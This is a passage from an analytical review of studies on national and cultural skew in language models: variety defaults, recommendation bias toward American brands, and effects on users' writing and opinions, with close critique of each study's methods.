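Most models default to Brazilian Portuguese. This suits most speakers, because Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, but it is a fault when the user has asked for European Portuguese. Models that started out weak in the European variety tended to drift back towards Brazilian usage as the conversation went on. *ALBA* (2026), another Portuguese benchmark, notes that Brazilian influence is hard to avoid even when the user writes in European Portuguese.

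Gemini graded its own answers in this test, but its scores agreed well with two linguists' scores on a sample of answers from 12 models. A separate classifier also rated Gemini's European Portuguese at 99.3.

Chinese has a similar problem. A computer mouse is a *shubiao* in mainland China and a *huashu* in Taiwan, so converting a mainland text to traditional characters isn't enough to make it Taiwanese. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the definitions of 110 items that have different names in the two places and asked for each word, once in the mainland's simplified characters and once in Taiwan's traditional ones. Ten of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were right more often in simplified characters. All 11 were more likely to give the mainland word when asked in traditional characters than the Taiwanese word when asked in simplified ones.

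Most of the same models, however, favoured Taiwanese names when they had to pick the best employee from a list of ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names.

### Prose that sounds translated

Even correct sentences can read like a translation. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) gives the example of a selfie of you "tittandes in i kameran", which copies the English "looking into the camera". The idiomatic Swedish is "när du tittar mot kameran" ("when you look at the camera").

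To measure this in text that models write from scratch, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on speeches from the European Parliament. It learned to tell original German from German translated by people, partly by the frequency of ordinary words. The word *auch* ("also") is more common in original German, for instance, and *äußerst* ("extremely") in translations. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time on human text in both German and Spanish. The researchers then had two models continue speeches in each language, and asked a native speaker to judge a few sentences:

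| Text | Classifier: translated | Native reader: translated |
|---|---|---|
| German, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2% | 0% |
| German, Llama 3.3 | 37.6% | 37.5% |
| Spanish, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.6% | 28.6% |
| Spanish, Llama 3.3 | 34.7% | 28.6% |

The readers were two of the researchers. They judged only 60 sentences per language, drawn from many kinds of text, so each percentage is based on a handful of sentences. They mostly noticed odd words, which the models largely avoided. The models differed from native writers in how often they used common words, which few people would consciously notice.

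The classifier also flagged some of the models' English as translated, so it may partly be detecting machine-written style. With a more carefully selected set of speeches, it flagged almost none of the English but still flagged a good deal of the German.

Models' writing may sound translated because they work partly in English internally, an idea Wendler and colleagues tested with the logit lens. It may also sound that way because they learned from translated text. Both models sounded less translated in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, and Valentini and colleagues think this may be because less translated text exists in Greek and Pashto. That would support the translated-text explanation, but the classifier was less accurate in Pashto. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) links unnatural phrasing in models' translations to supervised fine-tuning.

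### Do national models do better at home?

Chinese models know more about traditional Chinese culture than American ones. In late 2025, Liu, Zhao and colleagues asked six Chinese and four American models 629 questions in Chinese, with web search turned off (*The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, 2026). The Chinese models led by 6.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 10.7 on fill-in-the-blank questions and 16.4 on short-answer questions. Kimi K2 answered all 600 multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions correctly. GPT-5.1 got 90% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 6 of the 29 short-answer questions. Asked to recite three poems about the winter solstice, it included one about a different festival.

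The lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The questions come from a college's 2018 knowledge competition and are available online, so some models may have trained on them. With only 29 short-answer questions, the 16.4-point lead amounts to about five questions. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Baidu's model, all Chinese, were among the seven models out of ten that failed a question about the four great tragedies of the Yuan dynasty.

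A national model can win such a test because it knows more about its country or because it is better at answering questions in general. One way to separate the two is to give the national model N and a rival R both local and general questions:

Local advantage = (N_local − R_local) − (N_general − R_general)

Suppose a national model scores 70 on local questions and 50 on general ones, while its rival scores 75 and 80. The national model trails by 5 points on local questions and by 30 on general ones, so its local advantage is 25 points. It does far better on local questions than its general score would suggest, but the rival is still the better choice for them.

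Liu, Zhao and colleagues asked no general questions for comparison, but they mention that GPT-5.1 came first in a general ranking of models in Chinese that November. Its poor short answers are therefore more likely due to a lack of cultural knowledge than to weak Chinese or reasoning.

General ability matters more when a task has several steps. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026) tests coding agents on tasks that depend on the language, region and culture of ten language communities. The best of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google failed 36.9% of the time. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 31.9 points. Better coding probably accounts for most of that gain, since OpenAI is unlikely to have taught the model that much more about Serbia or Turkey between the two versions.

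National models can also fail to outperform foreign ones in their own country's language, as the Portuguese results show. Gervásio is a Llama model that its Portuguese developers retrained for European Portuguese, yet the small version's Portuguese was no more European than that of an ordinary Llama of the same size. EuroLLM and Apertus, both built by European public projects, also defaulted to Brazilian usage. AMALIA was the only model with a strong European default. Its developers, some of whom created the test, used European Portuguese in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

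When the user specified a variety, Gemini still followed the instruction better than AMALIA. Gemini scored 99.8 when told to write European Portuguese and 4.1 when told to write Brazilian, while AMALIA scored 95.9 and 34.8. A user in Lisbon who never gives instructions is better served by AMALIA, but one who specifies the variety may do better with Gemini. These scores measure only the variety of Portuguese, so they don't show whether AMALIA knows more about Portugal. Sarvam's prices are low, but Arimbur and colleagues didn't test how well its models answer questions about India.

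The Taiwanese models had mixed results too. Breeze was the only model in the study by Lyu and colleagues that did about equally well in both scripts. Taiwan-LLM, trained mainly on traditional Chinese, failed to name a pineapple from its definition in either script, while GPT-4o got it right in both.

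## Whose products, suppliers and places do assistants recommend?

Shopping advice rarely has one right answer, so a preference for one country's firms becomes visible only over many questions. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim found an early sign of such a preference in 2024, when models described global brands much more positively than local ones. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked models for recommendations. They put 2,070 questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, using a method they call ChoiceEval. They collected the answers in English, from Sweden, in March 2025, and the models have since been replaced.

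### How ChoiceEval counts recommendations

People who ask for advice have different priorities, so Rienecker and colleagues started with nine types of user based on VALS, a marketing scheme that groups consumers by values and way of life. One type wants to save money, for example, and another wants the newest technology. GPT-4o adapted each type to each of ten topics and wrote 23 questions that such a person might ask, for a total of 207 questions per topic. Six topics were commercial, including hotel chains and running shoes, and four were cultural, including universities and wine regions.

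The researchers asked every question in a new chat. GPT-4o then read each answer five times, listing the top five recommendations each time, and the five names it listed most often made the final list. A person merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France" and checked the lists for fifteen questions per topic, finding no errors.

Each model had favourites that it recommended to nearly every type of user. Tesla was in about nine out of ten lists of electric cars from all three models, including DeepSeek. Averaged across topics, a model's favourite appeared in 70% to 76% of its lists. Rienecker and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't adapt to the user, but a market leader can easily make a list of five, and many human advisers would also mention Tesla to almost anyone.

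To measure geographic preference, the researchers counted the list places that went to American companies, universities and cities, and those that went to another region. For each type of user they calculated

LOR = log((n_US + 0.5) / (n_other + 0.5))

and averaged the results over the nine types. Adding 0.5 prevents a division by zero. Converting the averages back into ordinary ratios gives the number of American recommendations for each European one:

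| Topic | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Hotel chains | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Running shoes | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Telecommunications | 21 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Universities | 12 | 8.6 | 13 |
| Weekend cities | 47 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

Rienecker and colleagues conclude that GPT and Gemini strongly favour American entries and that DeepSeek does so less. Much of DeepSeek's lower average preference for them comes from weekend cities, the only topic in which it preferred Europe. When the log ratios are averaged over all eight topics in the analysis, American entries outnumbered Asian ones by 8.5 to 1 for Gemini and 5.5 to 1 for DeepSeek, but without weekend cities the ratio was about 6.7 to 1 for both. DeepSeek also favoured American universities over European ones more strongly than either American model did.

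The counting method probably exaggerates some of the ratios. The researchers left out any name that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers on a topic, which undercounts regions whose recommendations are spread over many names. If a model recommended twenty European hotel groups, each in 3% of its answers, none of them would count. The largest ratios also depend on the added 0.5. GPT's ratio of American to Asian universities was about 143 to 1, which is what the formula gives for roughly 70 American places and no Asian ones.

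### Is market share the right baseline?

The United States has several large laptop brands and Europe has hardly any, so a ratio of 1 isn't a sensible target. Rienecker and colleagues therefore compared some of the lists with outside figures. Four of the ten best-selling footwear brands are American, three are European and three are Asian, but the models mostly recommended American running shoes. The ten cities Gemini recommended most often for a weekend were all in the United States, while eight of the ten cities with the most international visitors are in Asia and two are in Europe.

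These comparisons vary in quality. International visitor numbers are a poor guide to weekend trips, since few people cross an ocean for two nights. Gemini most often suggested Asheville, North Carolina, which is a reasonable weekend trip from Atlanta but not from Stockholm. For universities, the researchers used a ranking, which measures reputation and research more than whether a particular student could attend.

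The telecommunications answers look worst when measured against the user's own market instead of the world's. Verizon appeared in 88% of Gemini's lists and 85.5% of DeepSeek's, though it doesn't sell mobile plans to Swedish households. The models may not have known that the questions came from Sweden, but they could have asked where the user lived.

Even in the right market, recommendations can differ from market share for reasons unrelated to nationality. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for brands in five categories, 40 times each, with web search turned off. The models never named four well-known American brands: L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer for hiking jackets, and Craftsman and Black+Decker for cordless drills. A researcher who saw a large Polish brand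 left out in the same way might easily attribute the omission to its nationality.

Malthouse and colleagues found that a brand's prominence in the answers correlated more strongly with how often people searched for it on Google (0.63) than with advertising or press coverage. A fairer test of national skew might therefore compare foreign and American brands with similar search volumes.

A slight preference for familiar names can also produce very lopsided recommendations. In *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), three models chose between skincare products with identical specifications and recommended the well-known brands every time. That advantage disappeared when a competitor's customer rating was higher by less than a tenth of a star. An assistant with little information about the products may therefore recommend the most familiar name, which is often American if most of its training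 text is in English.

### Accounting software in four countries

ChoiceEval used one language and one location, so it can't separate their effects. A probe of ChatGPT on 29 and 30 August 2026 varied both. Its author connected to the website through Germany, Norway, Türkiye and Estonia, without logging in, and asked for accounting software for a freelancer. Each combination of country and language had six identical runs. These are some of the results:

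| Asked from | Asked in | Suppliers named |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | Norwegian | Only Norwegian ones |
| Oslo | English | Mostly global ones |
| Tallinn | Estonian | An Estonian one in all six runs |
| Tallinn | Russian | An Estonian one in four runs, a global one in all six |
| Tallinn | English | No Estonian ones |
| Berlin | Turkish | Mainly German ones |

The two Oslo results differ only in language, so the connection can't explain the change. An immigrant freelancing in Oslo who writes in English must follow the same Norwegian tax rules as everyone else, but may never hear of the programs designed for those rules. The other countries showed much the same pattern. When the language matched the country, a global brand came first in only 1 of 24 runs. In English, local brands never came first in Tallinn or Istanbul, and a local supplier came up only once or twice in Berlin and Oslo.

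When asked in Turkish from Berlin, ChatGPT replied in Turkish but named mainly German firms, which is what a Turkish speaker with a business in Germany needs. Language alone therefore did not determine which country's suppliers it named. Nobody had logged in or mentioned Germany, so the location must have come from the connection.

The result for Russian, the first language of a large minority in Estonia, fell between those for Estonian and English. None of the connections was in Russia, so the probe doesn't show which suppliers a Russian speaker there would get.

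The author also asked about project-management software, to check whether local languages bring up local firms in general. ChatGPT named no domestic suppliers in any language, although some exist. The author attributes this difference to regulation. Accounting programs have to handle national VAT rules, electronic invoices and filing formats, whereas a Norwegian and a German agency can use the same planning tool. In two of the six English answers from Tallinn, ChatGPT discussed these national requirements but then recommended only foreign products.

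Regulation is a plausible explanation, but the two kinds of software differ in other ways too. Global firms may dominate project management more, for example. Testing a third category with strong local suppliers and few national rules, such as furniture, would help distinguish between these explanations.

The author predicted that the English answers would include some Estonian accounting firms, because these firms publish documentation in English for foreigners who run Estonian companies online. None appeared, which suggests that English pages aren't enough to get a supplier recommended in English.

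Automatic brand counts can also be wrong when brand names are ordinary words. A program that searches for the planning tool Monday will count an English answer that mentions a deadline on Monday, but not a Norwegian one, where the day is *mandag*. Such false matches would add global brands to the English answers only, creating a language effect that doesn't exist, so somebody has to read the matches in context.

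The author heads a company that sells measurements of how visible brands are in AI answers, and it could benefit from the conclusion that firms should measure this in every language. The author disclosed this interest and published the records of all 234 runs, so others can recount the results.

### The same question six times

ChatGPT's top recommendation changed between identical runs for four of the six prompts tested for stability. The rate was the same on the website and through OpenAI's API, whether web search was on or off. Changes in search results therefore can't be the only cause of the instability.

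The two prompts that gave the same winner every time may not be stable either. If a brand wins a share p of all runs, the chance of seeing at least one other winner in six runs is

1 − p⁶

This is 88% for a brand that wins 70% of the time, but only 47% for one that wins 90% of the time.

Six runs per language are enough to support the largest contrasts. In Tallinn, an Estonian supplier appeared in all six Estonian runs and none of the six English ones. If language made no difference and those six appearances fell at random among the twelve runs, all of them would fall in Estonian runs about once in 924 times. The difference between Estonian and Russian is much less certain. An Estonian supplier appeared in four of the six Russian runs, and a random split would favour Estonian by that much about 23% of the time.

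Individual answers vary, but totals over many questions can be very stable. For *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro 250 questions, five times each, in February and again in September. The ranking of the 50 brands by share of recommendations hardly changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.994. A consistent tilt over hundreds of questions is therefore probably not a temporary fluke.

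*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) distinguishes the randomness in a model's choice of words from differences due to the model, the date and the wording of the prompt. Repeating the same question averages out only the randomness in word choice.

### Local champions and global brands

A larger study by the probe's author covered 66 brands from eleven northern, Baltic and central European markets. In April and May 2026, it collected 35,640 answers in twelve languages from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, all with web search. Switching a buyer's question from English to the brand's home language raised the recommendation share of local champions by 0.80 and that of global brands by 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Local champions, almost absent from answers in English, appeared in nearly every answer in their home language.

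The two increases aren't quite comparable. A global brand that already appears in most English answers has little room to rise, so some of the difference may reflect where each group started. The author also classified the brands as global or local by hand. Still, an increase of 0.80 is too large for a few doubtful classifications to explain, and it agrees with the results for accounting software.

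The study found smaller differences in how favourably the assistants described the brands. These differences are less reliable because the software that scored the tone was trained on tweets and tended to score long answers too negatively. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) warns that when such scores differ between languages, the difference can come from the scoring as well as from the answers.

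### Do American models overlook Chinese brands?

Huang, Situ and Ye (2026), in *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models*, report that American models, which they call international, mentioned Chinese brands in 31.2% of answers to English questions, while Chinese models did so in 96.8%. American models mentioned Western brands in 72.1% of answers, and Chinese models in 81.3%. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers attribute the gap between the two groups to training data.

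These figures are hard to interpret as recommendations because seven of the ten question types name the brand, as in "What is [Brand]?" or "What is the pricing for [Brand]?", and a model can hardly answer those without mentioning it. For these types, the study measures at most whether a model recognises a brand. GPT-4o repeated the name of a Chinese platform, Zhizibianjie, when it replied that it had no information about it. Yet the researchers recorded no mentions of that platform by any American model, so they must have been counting something other than appearances of the name.

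The figures for questions that don't name a brand are even stranger. Chinese models supposedly mentioned the target brand in 92.1% of answers to "best tools" questions. If each of the study's 30 brands was the target equally often, a typical answer would have to mention about 28 of them, and real recommendations are seldom that long.

Other details also cast doubt on the figures. The researchers removed 891 questions containing Chinese characters, mostly about Chinese brands, but their overall rates exactly match what they would be if equal numbers of questions remained for Chinese, Western and mixed brands. The paper appeared in January 2026 but dates its data to November and December 2026. Zhizibianjie, its main example of a brand that American models overlook, is also part of the name of the researchers' company, although they declare no commercial relationship with the brand. American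 models may well know less about Chinese software, but 31% and 97% shouldn't be used as estimates of the difference.

Even if a brand really is absent from a model's recommendations, it may still have been in the training data, contrary to what Huang and colleagues assume. Malthouse and colleagues showed that their models had information about two brands that the models had never named. When the prompt described a suitable buyer without mentioning the brand, Craftsman appeared in 35% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When the prompt borrowed phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%.

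### Does the shift come from web search or the model?

An assistant answering in Norwegian might name Norwegian suppliers because its search finds Norwegian pages, or because Norwegian words make the model more likely to produce those names. The links that assistants display might help distinguish these explanations. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, examined 131,514 of these links from the data behind the twelve-language study.

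Wikipedia was the most cited site in eleven of the twelve languages. In Lithuanian, a site that combines a business newspaper and a company directory came first. The mix of source types, such as news and company websites, also hardly varied with language. However, Wikipedia received only 4% to 6% of the links in the languages where it led, and that count combines all its language editions. The other links could still lead to quite different firms. Search may therefore supply different material in each language, so these similarities don't show that the model causes the shift.

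Żatuchin doesn't claim that citations reveal the cause. An assistant can read pages without citing them, or add links after it has chosen an answer. Żatuchin also couldn't reproduce an earlier finding that 85.7% of the links led to sites the brands didn't own, and withdrew it in the revised version of the audit.

There is better evidence that search results change with language. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked several assistants 100 questions about products such as laptops and headphones, in English and five other languages. ChatGPT cited almost entirely different sites in each language, whereas Claude mostly reused the same English ones. If search were the main reason recommendations differ between languages, ChatGPT's recommendations should change with language much more than Claude's. Chen and colleagues compared the websites cited rather than the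 brands recommended, so this prediction remains untested.

Searching in a language doesn't always lead to sources from the user's country, either. *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of answers to mental health questions, found that Spanish answers often cited Spanish-language pages of the US government. Assistants cited national websites in 38% of cases for Japanese and Spanish, but in 3.3% for Twi and Nepali. ChatGPT gave no sources in a third of its Twi answers. For speakers of such languages, the model's own knowledge may matter more because search contributes less.

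In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced brands from cited pages into the answers of Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao. Only 8.3% of the brands on the cited pages appeared in the answer. The rate rose from 2.1% for brands on one cited page to 59.9% for those on eleven or more. About 13% of the brands in the answers weren't on any cited page.

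These results suggest that both search and the model affect which brands an assistant recommends. Search supplies many more names than an answer can hold, and the model seems more likely to pick those that several pages repeat. The 13% doesn't measure the model's own share, because an assistant may have read pages it didn't cite, and the model may have been able to name many of the brands on cited pages without search.

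The app can also steer a buyer even if the model itself has no preference. Zhen and colleagues found shopping or service cards in 22% of answers in Alibaba's Qwen app, rising to 72% when the user asked for a comparison. Nearly all the cards led to Taobao, Alibaba's own marketplace. The web version of Qwen showed no cards.

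## Does the skew change what users write and create?

The effect of a skewed answer depends mostly on whether people ignore it, correct it or copy it into an essay or email. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how AI suggestions affect writing in a study of 60 Indians and 58 Americans recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each participant had always lived in one country and wrote four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

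The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Each suggestion was at most ten words long, and writers pressed Tab to accept it. GPT-4o was not instructed to be American, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

### Did Americans gain more from the suggestions?

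| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task, without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per task, with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted in a task | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text from AI | 53% | 42% |

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Indians took 35% less time with AI and Americans 30% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The time saved therefore doesn't support their conclusion that AI increased Americans' productivity more than Indians'.

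The conclusion depends on another measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Americans scored higher on it, but it doesn't isolate what a suggestion adds, because it also reflects how fast people write on their own. If two people both write 24 words a minute with AI, but one accepts four suggestions and the other accepts six, the first scores 6 and the second scores 4. Their scores would differ this way even if each suggestion saved them both the same amount of time and the second person just typed more slowly. The Indian participants were slower without AI too.

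The researchers also argue that Indians had to correct the suggestions more often, since they changed at least one in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. But they tested this difference on 100 random resamples of each group's data, and almost any gap will look significant with enough resamples. With so few participants, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance. The safest reading is that Indians relied more on the suggestions than Americans did, and saved about as much time. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) also found that Indian participants accepted more suggestions than Americans.

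### Did Indians write more like Americans?

Agarwal and colleagues compared the essays by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and measuring the cosine similarity between pairs on the same topic. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 when both groups wrote without AI and 0.54 when both wrote with it.

This could simply mean that both groups had moved towards GPT-4o's way of writing. The researchers therefore compared the two groups' essays when only one group had AI. Indians with AI became more similar to unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans with AI became more similar to unaided Indians by 0.12. The claim that AI moves writing towards American style in particular depends on the difference between these two small effects.

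The vocabulary results give some support to the idea that AI makes Indians' writing more like Americans'. Without AI, Indians used a less varied vocabulary than Americans. With AI, the variety of their vocabulary rose to the American level, which didn't change. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

A simple classifier's accuracy in telling the two groups apart also fell, from 90.6% on unaided essays to 83.5% on those written with AI. On the leave-request emails, which mentioned no festivals or famous people that could reveal the writer's group, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time.

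Some of the essays written with AI lost local detail. One essay about Diwali written without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one written with AI mentioned family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". The evidence that people's actual preferences changed is much weaker. No Indians writing without AI chose sushi as a favourite food, while three writing with AI did. An Indian public figure was the choice of 13 of 24 Indians without AI (54%) and 16 of 36 with it (44%), but these groups are small.

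### Can the influence run the other way?

Mismatches other than an American model influencing Indian writers are also possible. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each write three emails to a boss in their own language. In the emails, they asked for a favour, disagreed with a decision or refused a task. They wrote the first email alone. For each of the other two, they could request a complete AI draft and edit it. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect, with many apologies and polite requests.

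The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of them than Americans when writing alone. With AI, the number changed by these amounts:

| | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups' writing shifted most when the draft was foreign to them, so the influence isn't limited to Western models and non-Western users. For example, an assistant with Japanese manners could change how Americans write to their bosses.

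People don't have to be especially susceptible to foreign drafts for this to happen. Suppose a writer normally uses b markers per 100 words, the draft contains d, and a share r of the final email comes from the draft. If the rest is in the writer's usual style, then

change = r × (d − b)

In an invented example with r = 0.9, a writer who normally uses 6 markers moves by 5.4 when given a draft that contains 12, but by only 0.9 when the draft contains 7. The mismatched draft has a larger effect only because it starts further from the writer's usual 6.

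People in the experiment edited very little. The share of their final words that came from the draft averaged between 87% and 95%. For Japanese participants, it was slightly lower with the direct draft (87%) than with the indirect one (90%). For Americans, it was about the same with either draft.

The experiment probably exaggerates the shift users would see in practice. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the candidate drafts, and Sakai and colleagues picked the pairs with the greatest contrast. The models' drafts also averaged 10.5 markers of indirectness when the prompt was in Japanese, compared with 7.8 when it was in English, so a Japanese employee who writes to an assistant in Japanese will often get a more suitable draft than the direct one in the experiment.

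Sakai and colleagues also excluded participants who didn't request both drafts. Among the Japanese participants, 97% requested both, compared with only 64% of the Americans. Some of the Americans who wrote everything themselves said that this felt more genuine or that they didn't trust AI with delicate matters.

### Creative work with ChatGPT and ErnieBot

A mismatch could also affect the quality of the work. In *AI models as cultural beings* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Tan, Han and colleagues compared people working with a model that matched their cultural background with people working with one that didn't. They used the American ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot. Their first study tested versions 3.5 and 4 of each and found that the models' answers largely reflected the values of their own countries.

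The researchers judged the creative work on usefulness and novelty, and distinguished local tasks from global ones. Planning a promotion for one city's residents, for example, would be local, while planning one for customers everywhere would be global. People with a matching model produced more useful solutions to local tasks, but not more novel ones. Matching made no difference on global tasks.

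Tan, Han and colleagues attribute the gain to flow, the state of being so absorbed in an activity that it feels effortless. When a model reflects a user's cultural assumptions, the user may not have to keep stopping to explain a custom or reject an unsuitable idea. The effect seems to depend on those assumptions being relevant to the task. If a matching model were simply more pleasant to use, it should also have helped with global tasks, but it did not.

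A simpler explanation is that the matching model contained more information about the local audience and so produced better ideas. Those ideas could then have put people into a state of flow, rather than the flow producing the ideas. The order is hard to establish because researchers can assign people a model but can't directly assign them a level of flow.

The judge's background can matter too. *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* reports that Chinese and Western judges both rated stories from their own culture as more appropriate, but both rated the Chinese writers' stories as more original. Judges may therefore rate a solution as useful partly because it feels familiar to them. For a local task this isn't necessarily an error, since the local audience will also judge the result by its own standards.

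A third study replicated the result at work, using paired reports from supervisors and their subordinates. The effect is therefore less likely to exist only in artificial tasks, but field data is weaker evidence of cause. For example, employees who understand local customers well may also prefer a local assistant.

*AI and creativity* (Tan, 2024), a doctoral thesis, reports the same effect on local tasks, but it is an earlier account of the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also reports that people working with AI produced more creative results than either people or models alone. A badly matched assistant may therefore still be better than none, and the *PNAS Nexus* paper doesn't show that someone in Shanghai with access only to ChatGPT would do better without it.

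### Do slanted answers change people's opinions?

There is good evidence that talking with a slanted model can shift someone's political views, but the experiments concern American politics. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), people in the United States talked with three language models that all consistently expressed views favourable to Joe Biden. After five exchanges, participants leaned more towards voting for Biden. Many said they enjoyed the conversation and wanted to continue.

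In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which they had. As the title indicates, the slanted models could influence their decisions. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Williams-Ceci and others in which biased writing assistants also shifted users' attitudes on social issues. The students who ask ChatGPT in Chinese for essays on Chinese politics may likewise come to agree with essays they only meant to hand in.

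Applying these results to national models requires some guesswork. Most Americans already had an opinion of Biden, whereas a Brazilian who asks DeepSeek about a dispute in the South China Sea may have no opinion about it and could be easier to persuade. But they may also know that DeepSeek is Chinese and discount what it writes about China. A direct test would give people the same slanted answer under different company names and measure their opinions before and after.

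Such a test should also last longer than one conversation. In a study during Taiwan's 2020 election campaign, Kao, a political scientist at Loyola University Chicago, gave participants incentives to spend several weeks following the China Times, which belongs to a media group backed by Beijing. Kao combined surveys with records of the participants' web use. Researchers could assign people chatbots from different countries in much the same way.

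### Do users notice the skew?

Users notice some mismatches. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the first public figure that GPT-4o suggested to Indian participants was almost always Western, and none of them wrote about that person. But the style of their leave requests still became hard to distinguish from the Americans'. A slightly more American way of asking for leave is easier to miss than an unwanted celebrity. People may also notice a change of style and not mind it. Sakai and colleagues' email experiment doesn't show whether participants missed the change or accepted it.

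Telling people about a slant in advance seems to weaken its influence. Gao and colleagues found that describing an AI's values reduced people's reliance on its writing suggestions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. The study compared three groups of about 500 people who discussed policy issues with a chatbot. One group first saw a label identifying it as AI, another saw a notice that it intended to persuade them, and the third saw neither.

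At least 98% of every group knew that they had talked to a chatbot, so people learn little from a label that only identifies it as AI. Only 79% of those who saw the more useful notice remembered it afterwards, and 29.5% of the group with no label wrongly reported having seen one.

Omissions are probably harder to notice than slanted wording. Users can see a refusal, but someone who has never heard of the Great Firewall can't tell that an answer about internet censorship in China has left it out. The writer of the Diwali essay could have restored the missing goddess from memory, but people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. To measure this, researchers could give one group a complete answer and another the same answer without a key fact, then ask both groups how complete their answer seemed and what they would want to check.

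### Will cultures grow more alike?

Sakai and colleagues suggest that the effect could spread beyond the people who use AI. If Japanese employees send more direct emails, their colleagues may come to expect directness and write that way themselves. This is plausible, but both writing experiments lasted only one session, and neither tested whether people's unaided writing changed afterwards.

Studies of online forums over several years provide weaker long-run evidence than they seem to, because their usual measure has a serious flaw. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on one Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The earlier study used the average cosine similarity between embeddings, and with the type of embedding it used, longer comments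 look more alike whatever they are about.

The average comment by these conservatives shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. This made their comments appear to grow less alike until 2022 and then level off, which looked like a change in trend caused by AI. To test whether length explained the pattern, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any real change in what people were writing. The random comments reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. Once they corrected for length, no reliable difference remained.

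They found the same problem on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where answers on two technical sites had grown slightly longer after ChatGPT's release. The measure again suggested that the writing had become more alike, but random answers of the same length produced the same effect in full.

The flaw is much less likely to undermine Agarwal and colleagues' result, because they randomly assigned which writers used AI, the essays were similar in length, and they used a different type of embedding. Liu and Shu also reanalysed 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which people who had seen an AI-written idea wrote stories that were more similar to one another. Liu and Shu found the same effect with all three types of embedding they tried. One common correction reversed it, but they traced the reversal to a fault in the correction.

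Liu and Shu's results don't show that AI leaves culture unchanged, either. They compared political groups and technical sites in English, so a shift in Indian or Japanese writing might not appear in their data. Sakai and colleagues propose following the same people before, during and after a period of using AI, and checking how they write without it.

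## How can an assistant be tested for skew?

There is no standard way to audit a model for skew. When NIST, the American standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), it observed that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. But most audits involve the same eight steps, and a mistake in an early step is hard to correct later.

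1. Choose the baseline before collecting any answers, because it determines what outside data the audit needs, such as local survey results or market figures. If the audit includes survey questions, use several wordings, since small changes can alter a model's answers.
2. Write the questions from local sources in every country under study, such as newspapers, school books and consumer forums. Include control questions about countries or firms unconnected with the suspected skew.
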